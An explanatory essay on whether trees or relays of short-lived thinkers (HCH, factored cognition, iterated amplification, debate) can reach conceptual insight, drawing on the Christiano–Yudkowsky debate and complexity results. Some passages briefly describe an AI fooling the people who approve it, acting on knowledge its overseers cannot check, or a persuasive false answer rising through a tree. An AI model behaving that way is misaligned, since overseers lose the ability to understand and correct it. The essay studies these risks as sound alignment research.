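# Whether conceptual insight can come from many bounded, short-lived thinkers

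## What is the dispute about?

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems under human control, have proposed building a powerful system out of many bounded thinkers. A bounded thinker is a person, or a run of an AI model, that works for a short, fixed time, sees only a little material, and afterwards keeps no memory except its written notes. Other researchers doubt that any number of such thinkers could produce a scientific breakthrough, which they think requires one mind that has thought about the problem for months or years.

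The mathematician Andrew Wiles is a natural example for the doubters. He spent seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, most of them in deliberate isolation, thinking about the problem from waking until sleep. In an interview for NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, he compared the work to exploring a dark mansion, where he would bump into the furniture in one room for about six months, find the light switch, and move on to another dark room. The breakthroughs might take a day, he said, but they "couldn't exist without" the months of stumbling. A million mathematicians who each got one day with the problem and left notes for the rest would together have about 2,700 years of working time, nearly 400 times what Wiles had. The dispute is over whether they could have found the proof, and which parts of the work they could have done.

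### Finding, carrying out and checking

A crowd might be good at one part of a discovery and bad at another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher William Whewell in 1840 divided discovery into having an idea (the "happy thought"), developing it and testing it. Conceptual insight belongs to the first part, because it is a new way of representing a problem that makes a solution reachable. Developing or testing an approach that someone already has is a different kind of work, even when it is hard.

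Fermat's theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Wiles became a researcher he put the problem aside, because the only techniques for it were 130 years old and did not seem to get to its root. Then in 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from the Taniyama-Shimura conjecture, an open problem in mainstream mathematics. This link was a conceptual insight, and Wiles learned of it from a friend. He had to find more ideas himself. One came in May 1993, when a sentence in a research paper convinced him that he could finish the proof. His argument still contained an error, which he repaired after another year with Richard Taylor's help.

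So Wiles's case only partly supports the idea that insight comes from a lone mind. It does show how much understanding even checking a proof can take. Wiles told NOVA that a mathematician would have to study that part of the manuscript for two or three months before anyone could explain the error to them, which is far longer than a worker limited to one day has.

Whewell thought that no method could produce happy thoughts, and that they came only to geniuses whose minds were prepared. The lucky fact, he wrote, is "only the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed". Much of the dispute over bounded thinkers is about whether this preparation has to happen inside one head or whether notes and answers from other people can supply it.

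### A tree of Hughs

*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano first published in January 2016, describes the purest version of the proposal. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and offered it as the best way he knew to define precisely a person's "enlightened judgment" on a question. Nobody can build HCH, because nobody has a perfect imitation of Hugh, but it serves as an ideal for real systems to approximate.

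Readers of the post asked where the regress stops. If Hugh hands every question on unchanged, a commenter named Vaniver replied, the result is an infinite tower that never does any work. Hugh has to answer what he can and pass on only smaller questions. Vaniver gave the example of a mathematical conjecture:

1. The Hugh at the top cannot prove the conjecture, but sees that he could if he had three lemmas (smaller results used as stepping stones), A, B and C. He sends each to a separate copy.
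2. The copy who receives A cannot prove it either, but could with lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac, and sends those on.
3. The copy who receives Aa finds that he can prove it, and returns the proof.
4. The copy working on A looks at what has come back for Aa, Ab and Ac, which may include disproofs and failures. He then writes a conclusion about A or asks further questions.

Messages travel only up and down, so copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it.

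The example shows how a tree carries out a proof but is vague about how it finds one. The decisive step is the first, when someone who has just seen the conjecture realizes that A, B and C would be enough to prove it. If that takes a new way of looking at the problem, either one person must have the insight in one short sitting, or the tree must produce it less directly, for instance by asking copies to propose and compare approaches.

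How serious this is depends on how long each copy works. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, observed that HCH is a family of schemes that vary in who is copied and how much time each copy gets. The doubters would have much less to object to if each copy had seven years, but the question is far from settled if each has only an hour or a day.

### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

Ought, a non-profit research organisation that set out to study such schemes, used the name factored cognition for solving a hard intellectual task by splitting it into small subtasks, each solvable without knowing the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. During those minutes, you can also delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, who each have 15 minutes by their own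 clocks. If every copy gets 100 assistants too, you already command about 2,500 hours of work, more than a year of full-time labour, although no single worker spends longer than 15 minutes.

Iterated amplification, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), is a method for training an AI to approximate an enormous team of copies of one person. It starts with the person and a model that answers at random. The person answers easy questions alone, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The person then takes slightly harder questions, splits each into parts that the model can now handle, and combines the results. The model learns to give the combined answer in one step. With each repetition, the model learns to imitate a team slightly more capable than itself, and if all goes well, it ends up approximating the enormous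 team.

The finished model need not think in fragments. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because they accept that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately "can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". But the model learns from answers that come from the fragments. If the person and the helpers never arrive at an idea, the training data contains no example of it for the model to imitate.

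OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, states two assumptions. People must be able to identify clear smaller components of a task, and they must be able to do the smallest pieces themselves. For research, the first assumption is the one in doubt. The 2018 experiments did not test it, because they used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program did the splitting.

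### Why anyone wants short-lived thinkers

People propose short working lives mainly because they make training data easier to collect, not because they are good for thinking. A laboratory can record ten minutes of human work many thousands of times and train a model to imitate it, whereas a single recording of ten years' work takes ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the scheme, thought it had a one-day limit because trainers could not collect enough examples of people working for a month. His exchange with Christiano appeared as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ought knew of only one concrete way to turn thinking into training data, which was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts.

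Small written steps are also easier to inspect. Ought's later primer, also called *Factored Cognition*, distinguishes between systems whose reasoning steps people supervise and systems that people judge only by their final results. When one long-running mind develops an idea over months, a supervisor has little to read until the idea is finished.

A system that attends only to the question in front of it, which researchers call myopic, has less room to form long-range plans of its own. This is only partly reassuring, because a large system made of myopic parts may not be myopic as a whole.

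### How this differs from a team or a crowd

Christiano and colleagues support their central assumption by pointing to human organisations, which often outperform individuals. They add that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, because they have no office politics and can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel. They also note that the collaboration does not have to be efficient, as long as it helps at all.

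The comparison gives them only limited support. In an ordinary team, everyone knows roughly what the project is for, and most members stay for months. A worker in a fully factored scheme may solve part of a physics problem without knowing that it has anything to do with physics. Crowdsourcing also differs, though less obviously, because an organiser has usually divided the job in advance, or volunteers see the whole problem and choose where to help, for as long as they like. In factored cognition, the short-lived workers have to divide the problem themselves at every level, including the level where nobody yet knows what kind of problem it is.

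Proposals also differ in how one worker's results reach another. HCH is a tree in which each worker sees one question from the worker above and the answers from those below. In a chain, or relay, each worker inherits the notes and partial work of everyone before and works in whatever time is left after reading them. In a third arrangement, all the workers can read and add to a shared record. The choice affects where a worker could make an unexpected connection. A worker in one branch of a tree may hold a fact that another branch lacks, and neither will find out. With a shared record, somebody could notice the connection, provided the record is short enough to read in a working life of ten minutes or a day.

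### Three claims that people run together

*Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on how to study the idea, points out that people asking what HCH can do may mean its power, its competitiveness or its fidelity to the person inside it. For conceptual insight there are likewise three claims to keep apart:

- Such a group can reach the insight at all, given enough members.
- It can do so at a tolerable cost, compared with one long-lived thinker or with an AI trained in some other way.
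- Its members can follow what the whole is doing.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. A tree of thinkers that proves the same lemma thousands of times may need an absurd amount of work to reach its theorem. A group may also succeed without its members following the reasoning, because clerks with a good enough rulebook can carry out by hand the steps of any computer program, including one far cleverer than they are. Yudkowsky called this prospect the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces fluent Chinese by applying rules to symbols he does not understand. The claim that the members can follow the reasoning matters as much for safety as the other claims, because the clerks' good intentions do not constrain a program that none of them understands.

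Christiano is optimistic about what the tree could figure out. A commenter, cousin_it, asked him what it could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day each, or about 1.1 billion working days (three million years) in total. Christiano guessed that this was "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could include pointers to other material. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less hopeful. Cousin_it was one of them, and objected that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Christiano has claimed less about the resources the tree would need. In the HCH post, he did not know whether versions that someone could actually build would be as capable as the AI they were built on.

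Yudkowsky doubts both that a group of short-lived thinkers would reach conceptual insights and that its members would understand how it had done so. In the MIRI exchange, he asked how one-day agents who start out knowing only arithmetic would ever invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly operating some other intelligence. He was less doubtful about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he thought could do nice things but might go wrong in other ways. Christiano granted that the difficulties were legitimate and that well-meaning agents could still form a system with bad aims. He attributed the remaining difference to "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped to settle it by finding and testing simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

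## Is there anything a tree of short-lived thinkers could never work out?

Proofs can settle part of this disagreement, and they favour Christiano. If the tree can be as large as necessary and every worker follows instructions perfectly, then with the right instructions it can find any computable answer, however short-lived its workers are. The proofs don't establish who would write those instructions or how many workers the job would need.

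### One variable each

Take a small logic puzzle in which x, y and z can each be true or false. Is there an x such that, for every y, there is a z that meets both of these conditions?

- At least one of x and y is true.
- Exactly one of y and z is true.

Suppose that no worker can deal with more than one variable. The tree can still answer:

1. The top worker handles x. She gives one helper the puzzle with x set to true and another helper the puzzle with x set to false. Her part of the question begins "is there", so she will answer yes if either helper does.
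2. The helper with x true handles y, and passes on one version with y true and one with y false. His part begins "for every", so he will answer yes only if both versions come back as yes.
3. The worker who receives y true finds that z false works. The worker who receives y false finds that z true works. Both report yes, so the helper does too, and so does the top worker.
4. In the other half of the tree, x and y both false breaks the first condition whatever z is, so that half reports no. The top worker needed only one yes.

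None of the workers had an idea or understood the whole puzzle. The same rules work for 50 variables, where the workers at the bottom of the tree check about 1.1 quadrillion combinations between them. One person checking a combination every second would need about 36 million years, but each worker in the tree would still have only a few minutes' work.

### What the proofs establish

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of that length. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) studied a scheme in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They modeled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time and proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, it can reach the right verdict on any problem in the class PSPACE.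 This class contains every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

In the logic puzzle, one debater picks x and z and tries to meet the conditions, while the other picks y and tries to break them. With 50 variables, the judge watches 50 choices and checks the conditions once, instead of a quadrillion times. But the debaters have to know which choices win, and Irving and colleagues assume they have unlimited computing power. Only the judge is bounded, so the theorem covers only checking an answer. In HCH, the bounded workers also have to find it.

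The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger extended the method to HCH and other schemes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed that the human can solve every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and nothing harder. He also assumed that the AI models can be arbitrarily powerful, that training makes them optimal, and that the human can consult them during training. A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, there is some strategy the human could follow that would make the optimal model answer correctly. His results are lower bounds, so a scheme might reach further than he proved. He soon raised the figure for ordinary HCH in a second post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), which gives these results:

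| Class | Problems it contains | Schemes that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating one person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Training a model to imitate weak HCH |
| NEXP | Yes-answers checkable in exponential time, given a proof | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by any program that always finishes | Training a model to imitate strong HCH |

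In weak HCH, workers exchange only plain text that is short enough to read. To reach EXP, Hubinger has them reconstruct a computer program's run. A worker asked about the program's state at step 1,000 asks other workers about step 999, applies one rule to their answers and reports the result. A 30-digit step number fits easily into a question, but answering that question may take a chain of about 10³⁰ questions. Irving and colleagues had matched amplification with PSPACE because they considered only trees of polynomial depth.

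### What pointers add

A worker in weak HCH cannot receive anything too long to read in one sitting. Strong HCH removes this limit by letting messages contain pointers, which are labels that stand for material stored elsewhere. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of a worker asked to multiply 300 by 5019, who sees only "What is #1 * #2?" The worker can open either label or pass it on unread. In the same way, a worker can receive a book as its first sentence and a pointer to the next sentence.

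Pointers can also refer to other workers. Someone who has asked a colleague for the size of an American football field can then ask the same colleague, "What about a soccer field?", without explaining the subject again. With real people, Ought would give the follow-up and the notes of the earlier exchange to a new person, accepting the loss of anything the first person thought but did not write down.

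With pointers, workers can carry out any computation. Each worker performs one step of a program on a small part of the program's memory and passes on a pointer to the rest. Hubinger uses this method to show that strong HCH reaches R, the class of decidable problems. Ought points out that a chain of workers with pointers is enough, even without a tree. So if a theorem has a formal proof, some arrangement of short-lived workers will eventually find it, if only by testing every possible proof in order of length.

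### Three million years in ten days

The trees in these proofs can be as large as the problem requires, but cousin_it's ten-level tree has a fixed size. It has one person at the top, ten on the next level, and so on down to a billion at the bottom. Each works for a day, for a total of three million years of work. The people at the bottom, who have nobody to delegate to, do nine-tenths of it.

If everyone sends out all ten questions at once, the longest chain of work takes only about ten days. The chain grows quickly if people wait for some answers before deciding what to ask next. With two rounds of five questions at every level, it takes 1,023 days, and with three rounds it takes 29,524 days, or about 81 years. If everyone asks one question at a time and waits for the answer, only one person works at a time, and the tree takes the full three million years. Research usually needs many rounds,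 because the answer to one question changes what is worth asking next.

Christiano said his guess about what this tree could discover depended on the person being copied. Cousin_it asked him to describe typical days for people at different levels, but the thread contains no reply.

Pointers, which Christiano assumed in his guess, partly answer cousin_it's objection that a day is too short to learn calculus. A worker who needs a derivative could send the expression to a helper and use the result without knowing calculus well. But this only works once somebody has invented the derivative. A fuller answer would have to explain how someone could first think of it in a day, and how a worker in a distant branch who needs one would learn that it exists.

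### Who writes the instructions?

Hubinger proves that a suitable strategy exists for every problem in a class. In each proof he supplies the strategy himself, and the workers only have to follow it. This is a much weaker result than showing that the workers would think of the strategy themselves. Printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is trivial by the same standard, because a program that already contains the proof can print it immediately, even though Wiles took seven years to find it.

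The workers also don't have to understand the instructions, which was Yudkowsky's worry in the MIRI exchange. People can check a good deal of reasoning without understanding it. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters arguing over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". The judge knows neither term, but can still see whether the conclusion follows from the statements both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling, and were unsure whether real people could do it reliably. They also noted that much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to mechanical steps.

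A tree with no good instructions can fall back on trying everything, which is sometimes enough. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was known for sudden flashes of insight, as its test case. In one story, he heard a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered in order from 1. The house numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right, and the puzzle is to find that house and the length of the street. A tree could give each possible street length to a different worker, and one of the 451 workers would report that house 204 works on a street of 288. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction (a number written as a nested series of fractions) that solved the whole class of such puzzles. The workers would solve this puzzle, but nothing in their reports would suggest the continued fraction.

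Christiano's tree could not find most interesting proofs by trying every possible string of symbols. If each of the billion people at the bottom tested a thousand strings in their day, together they could cover every eight-character string from a 30-symbol alphabet. But there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of a thousand characters, and most interesting proofs are longer still. To succeed, the tree would need a way to tell which few possibilities deserve attention. A good representation of the problem usually provides this.

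Complexity classes are also a poor guide to what people can do in practice, because they describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, while a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. A commenter on Hubinger's first post observed that he could solve small examples of a problem thought to be outside P, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. Irving and colleagues described their complexity arguments as "analogies only".

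### Work that more workers cannot shorten

Even with good instructions, some work may have to happen in sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles may take as much computation in total as one hard puzzle, but extra solvers speed up only the easy ones, because each square in a hard puzzle depends on others.

The standard formal example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a network of logic gates given its inputs. Each gate is trivial to work out, but its inputs may be the outputs of earlier gates, so a solver who starts in the middle lacks the inputs they need. The problem is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Liu and colleagues assume, as complexity theorists widely believe, that no such method exists. They call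 a problem inherently serial if no reasonable number of processors can solve it in far fewer steps than its size.

This does not contradict the results about trees, because a tree can shorten a long computation by doing an enormous amount of extra work. Suppose a process has 1,000 steps, and its state at any moment is 100 yes-or-no facts. If the workers knew the state at step 500, they could check both halves at the same time, then split each half again, and finish in about ten rounds. But they don't know that state, and they would have about 10³⁰ possibilities to try. A sufficiently powerful debater could name the right one. In Vaniver's example of a tree proving a conjecture, the Hugh at the top does something similar when he names three lemmas that would be enough to prove it. Once somebody has a good intermediate result, many people can share the work on either side of it, but finding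 that result may take the kind of insight that the tree was supposed to produce.

It is unclear how far research is serial in this sense. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns the hardest cases of each problem, and that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice or give a good enough approximation. Their evidence about reasoning comes from test questions. They cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck in which a language model did better on mathematics problems when it used its budget for one long chain of reasoning than when it took a vote among several shorter ones.

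Tasks that require many steps in sequence are a problem for wide, shallow trees, but not for short-lived thinkers as such. A million workers can carry out a million such steps if each starts from the previous worker's result.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built such a relay out of language models. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests they cite, leading models asked to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

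MAKER used a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, and started a new run for every move. Each run received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Several runs attempted each move, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other answer. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confusion. MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

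The voting did much of the work. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the system requires a lead of k votes, and the task has s steps, then Meyerson and colleagues estimate the chance of a perfect run as

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

Their estimate assumes that errors are independent and that there is only one wrong answer to beat. For a model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a perfect run of 20 disks is practically impossible without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 34 per cent, and requiring four raises it to about 99 per cent. Very short lives are an advantage for this kind of work because, in their analysis, giving each worker more steps makes the task much more expensive. A vote needs matching answers, and long answers rarely match exactly.

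Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt to study execution separately from insight, which they left for future work. It was the strategy that language models produced most often when they weren't given one. In an early extension, other agents proposed ways to split a task in two and voted on the proposals. This gave promising results on multiplying long numbers, a problem for which people have known good methods for centuries.

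Voting may be harder to extend to new ideas. It works only if the right answer at each step is more common than any particular wrong one, as it is when everyone knows the strategy and has to move one disk. Very few workers are likely to have an original idea, so a vote would tend to eliminate it. This matters little if others can check the idea quickly, because one success among a billion attempts is then enough. But a new concept may take months of development before anyone can tell it is better than its rivals, and a worker with one day would have to judge it before then.

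## Why do critics say that insight needs one mind?

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a system of short-lived thinkers could never do. Yudkowsky answered with his question about one-day agents who know only arithmetic. In the full version in the MIRI exchange, the agents are copies of one smart agent, and each can learn algebra in a day. They have to invent Hessian-free optimization without blindly running a cleverer mind.

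### An invention without a metaphor

Training a neural network means adjusting many numbers to make its error small, usually by taking small steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Better steps also account for how the slope itself changes, but for a million numbers that information fills a table, the Hessian, with a trillion entries. *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) adapted Hessian-free optimization, which never writes out the table, to neural networks. In its basic form, the method compares the slopes at two nearby points to find how the slope changes along one direction, and builds a good step from a manageable number of such comparisons.

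Yudkowsky chose this example because he could think of no everyday metaphor for it. Anyone who has felt a car accelerate has some idea of a second derivative. Martens describes a long, narrow valley where a walker who always heads straight downhill bounces between the walls and hardly moves along the floor. The valley image explains why curvature matters, but not how to use a table of a trillion numbers without having the table. Yudkowsky doubted that any metaphor could explain the method well enough for an engineer to use it. Even if one could, he thought, a person who did not understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

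He admitted that the example was slightly obsolete, because nobody used the method any more. According to *Improving Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm for Neural Networks* (2022), each update requires a lot of computation and can take hundreds of inner steps. That doesn't affect the argument, which is about how anyone could have thought of the method.

Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run an experiment, though not this exact one, because developing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018. He thought his approach could do things that seemed even harder to him, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would consider harder. In the comments under the exchange, he said there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break such a task into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors". If so, he hoped for good demonstrations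 within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, Christiano said that progress on easier questions had been reasonable but "much slower than I had hoped". He still did not think that inventing Hessian-free optimization was among the harder cases.

### Workers who cannot see what they are building

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to say what a large group of these agents would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a term Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

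Yudkowsky worried as much about safety as about ability. The room in Searle's thought experiment may understand Chinese, but the man inside cannot use the language to order the food he likes. Giving the workers permission to break the rules would not help, because they could not tell whether the system was using Hessian-free optimization for good or evil. Yudkowsky compared the worker's role to "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine", which is a very simple computer that can run any program.

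Christiano's case for safety was that systems go wrong because of specific pressures inside them. For example, a search for high approval can turn up ways to fool the people who give it. He wanted to start with weak agents that had no such pressures, combine them in a way that added ability but not these pressures, and repeat the process.

This reply makes the question about insight harder for him because, although a tree of workers can in principle run any program, he cannot rely on that if the program might be a dangerous mind. The group has to reach its insights by a route that is both possible and safe, and Yudkowsky could not see one.

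### What more time would buy

Yudkowsky also argued that amplifying a person would fail unless that person could become very smart given enough time. He imagined a network that plays Go and finds somewhat better moves when it runs for longer, but only up to a limit. You could train a second network to produce those better moves immediately, then run that one for longer too, but the play would never pass the limit, because the network gets no outside information about which moves win.

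Christiano conceded that amplification cannot do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He did not think this was a strong objection, because he expected that people, "even humans who only have a short period of time", would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face.

Yudkowsky was much less confident. He understood the realistic version of the plan to start with agents less intelligent than the average person, and he was not sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel. Christiano did not explain how it would. He thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be split up, and that experiments should settle the question.

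Zhu (2018), in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, supplied an argument for Christiano's side, in a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu held that every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller, easier ones. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, which seemed plausible to Zhu because people below that level made most of the progress in mathematics. Suppose also that someone 20 points lower needs 100 years to make one year's progress. Then the proof would take:

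- 200,000 years at an IQ of 160
- 20 million years at 140
- 2 billion years at 120

By these figures, the three million years of work in cousin_it's ten-level tree would be enough if the person copied had an IQ of 160, but not if they had an IQ of 140.

The calculation assumes what the critics dispute. In it, each person has one continuous life and remembers everything they have worked out, whereas a bounded thinker has to start again every day. It also assumes that extra time can always make up for lower ability. Christiano thinks this is true only above some threshold of ability, which most people pass and chimpanzees do not.

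In the FAQ, Zhu also asks how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket, and answers that knowledge would build up in a shared external memory while the people worked on it "much like ants in an ant colony". Zhu was still somewhat confused about the details. An ant does not understand the colony, so this answer comes close to describing what Yudkowsky feared.

### Is a week long enough?

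Some of the doubt goes away if the thinkers live longer. In the comments on the MIRI exchange, Christiano asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, one after another, could match one scientist who thought for a year. The sceptic said he would be surprised if they couldn't. But he didn't think ten million scientists with ten minutes each, about 1.7 million hours in total, could do what one scientist does in a week unless they became human transistors.

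His reason was catch-up time, the part of a thinker's working life spent learning enough to contribute. He guessed that a newcomer with a week might need a day or two to absorb what earlier scientists had learned and could then add something, while one with half an hour would never get that far. Another commenter feared that even a week might be too short for the most creative problems, because each scientist might spend all of it digesting earlier work and then hand over to someone who had to do the same.

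Christiano divided the abilities that seem hard to split into two kinds. One is creative insight, which he thought a group could replace with a search where many people propose ideas and others evaluate them. The other is skill that exists only as connections in somebody's brain, an argument he credited to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has often criticised his proposals. A fluent translator can translate a whole sentence but cannot write out all the knowledge behind this, so colleagues who each see one word cannot use it. Likewise, a scientist might have to hold an entire hypothesis in mind before their training helps. Christiano accepted that the group would lose such skills and have to relearn what it needed from evidence.

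He did not think this applied to calculus, which Yudkowsky had given as an example. He argued that people can distribute anything they can formalize, because one worker can track one condition that a theory must satisfy while another tracks the next. In his view, intuition only reaches the same results faster than the formal steps would.

That is a good answer for calculus as it appears in textbooks, but Yudkowsky's challenge was about inventing a theory, which requires thinking about it before the formal version exists. He argued in a later comment that the thinking people can put into words is only part of their intelligence. Someone who could reason aloud about Go but not learn from playing it would lack something essential, and would not make up for it in a reasonable time.

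### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Zhu raised his own doubt in 2019 in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Christiano's plan requires the people overseeing an AI, with help from other AI systems, to be able to work out whatever that AI has worked out. Otherwise the AI could act on knowledge they lack. Zhu imagined an AI that proved theorems the way Ramanujan seemed to. Mathematicians have since proved almost all of Ramanujan's nearly 3,900 results correct, so explicit reasoning in words was enough to check them. Zhu saw no reason to think such reasoning could also reproduce the intuitions they came from.

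Wei Dai guessed that the tree would have to reverse-engineer the AI, understand why its method worked and then reason in the same way. Christiano had assumed that this would take only a small multiple of the AI's computing budget. Wei Dai thought the computation needed could grow far faster than the budget, because the workers would have to work out how an opaque method operated and might need a new theory to explain why it succeeded. Another reader suggested treating any computation as suspect if the tree could not understand it within its budget. This would be safer, but the tree might then reject the ideas it could not have had itself.

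A later commenter replied that the legend exaggerates how strange Ramanujan's thinking was. Take the puzzle about the street, and call the house number x and the number of houses n. If the numbers on either side of the house have the same total, a little algebra gives

x² = n(n + 1)/2

Multiplying both sides by 8 and adding 1 turns this into

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, and the standard way to solve it uses continued fractions. House 204 on a street of 288 houses fits, since 577² − 8 × 204² = 1. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute, and continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work.

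Another famous story has a similar explanation. When Ramanujan's colleague G. H. Hardy mentioned that his taxi had had a dull number, 1729, Ramanujan answered that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, a mathematician who worked through Ramanujan's early notebooks and proved the theorems in them, says that Ramanujan had written this down before he came to Cambridge. Berndt believes that Ramanujan worked out every step of his results and that nothing simply came to him.

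If so, a tree has a better chance of finding the continued fraction than Zhu feared. One worker could write down the equation, a second could recognize it as Pell's, and a third could look up the method. But they would be relying on earlier mathematicians who had already solved Pell's equation and recorded their method. Ramanujan's speed is also some evidence for the critics, because it came from one person's years of work with continued fractions.

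### Good ways to divide a problem are scarce

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made a broader case in 2022. He presented it as an uncharitable, one-sided statement of his intuitions and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. He published the intuitions so that others could argue with them.

Wentworth accepts that people can divide some work very well, as on production lines, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about problems that involve the physical world. But a scheme that depends on splitting has to split every problem it is applied to, and then split the parts. If it fails on one necessary subproblem, the whole scheme fails. He expects this to happen because it is hard to find good new ways to divide a problem and to coordinate the people working on the parts.

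One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and who has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would write a much better one than the two would together. Businesses have had good financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and he thinks they still have no general solution. He also cited Ought's relay experiment, which he thought had failed just as anyone with experience of companies would expect.

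An engineer who commented on the post described how a team of ten works on a design problem before it is clear how to divide it into parts. The members keep explaining things to each other until they share much of the same understanding. They need that shared understanding because the best answer to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, or the discovery that they had misunderstood what the customer required. The engineer expected that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely. The example is close to conceptual insight because the solution comes from seeing that somebody divided the problem in the wrong place.

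Wentworth's other argument is about which answers reach the top. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question and report, with a compelling argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the worker above is convinced, they pass the report up another level. In cousin_it's tree, a billion people work at the bottom. If everyone above them passed on the most persuasive of ten answers, the answer at the top would be the most persuasive of a billion, whether or not it was true. This could happen even if everyone were honest. Because the danger depends on how well people check what they pass on, this argument is mainly about checking ideas, while the laser example is about finding them.

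### Would copies of one person do better?

Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but thought Wentworth relied too heavily on intuitions from ordinary organisations. The members of a company have different interests, and each has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve. In the economic theories he had studied, most of the waste in firms and markets comes from such conflicts and would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. Companies also have to pay people to coordinate the work. In HCH, the workers are copies of one person, and their labour is in theory free and unlimited. Wei Dai asked why shared goals and free labour would not be enough.

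Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought the main difficulty was getting information to the people who needed it. Another commenter supported him by describing housemates who trusted each other but spent hours every week during the pandemic negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that each of them would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiation stopped. Nobody had been cheating, but they needed a price to know how much their choices affected the others.

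Wei Dai replied that an activity that is slow and laborious for people need not be a problem for a tree with unlimited labour. Wentworth's evidence shows that goodwill alone does not solve coordination problems. But none of the start-ups could assign a thousand people to improve a single explanation, so we can't infer from their troubles how much a very large tree could gain by doing so.

Another difference is that one AI model could fill every position in the tree. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, pointed out that its designers would then have to develop a good working procedure only once, while a human organisation has to train every new employee. Wentworth accepted this point and said that if this was what would make HCH better than existing institutions, testing it should be a high priority.

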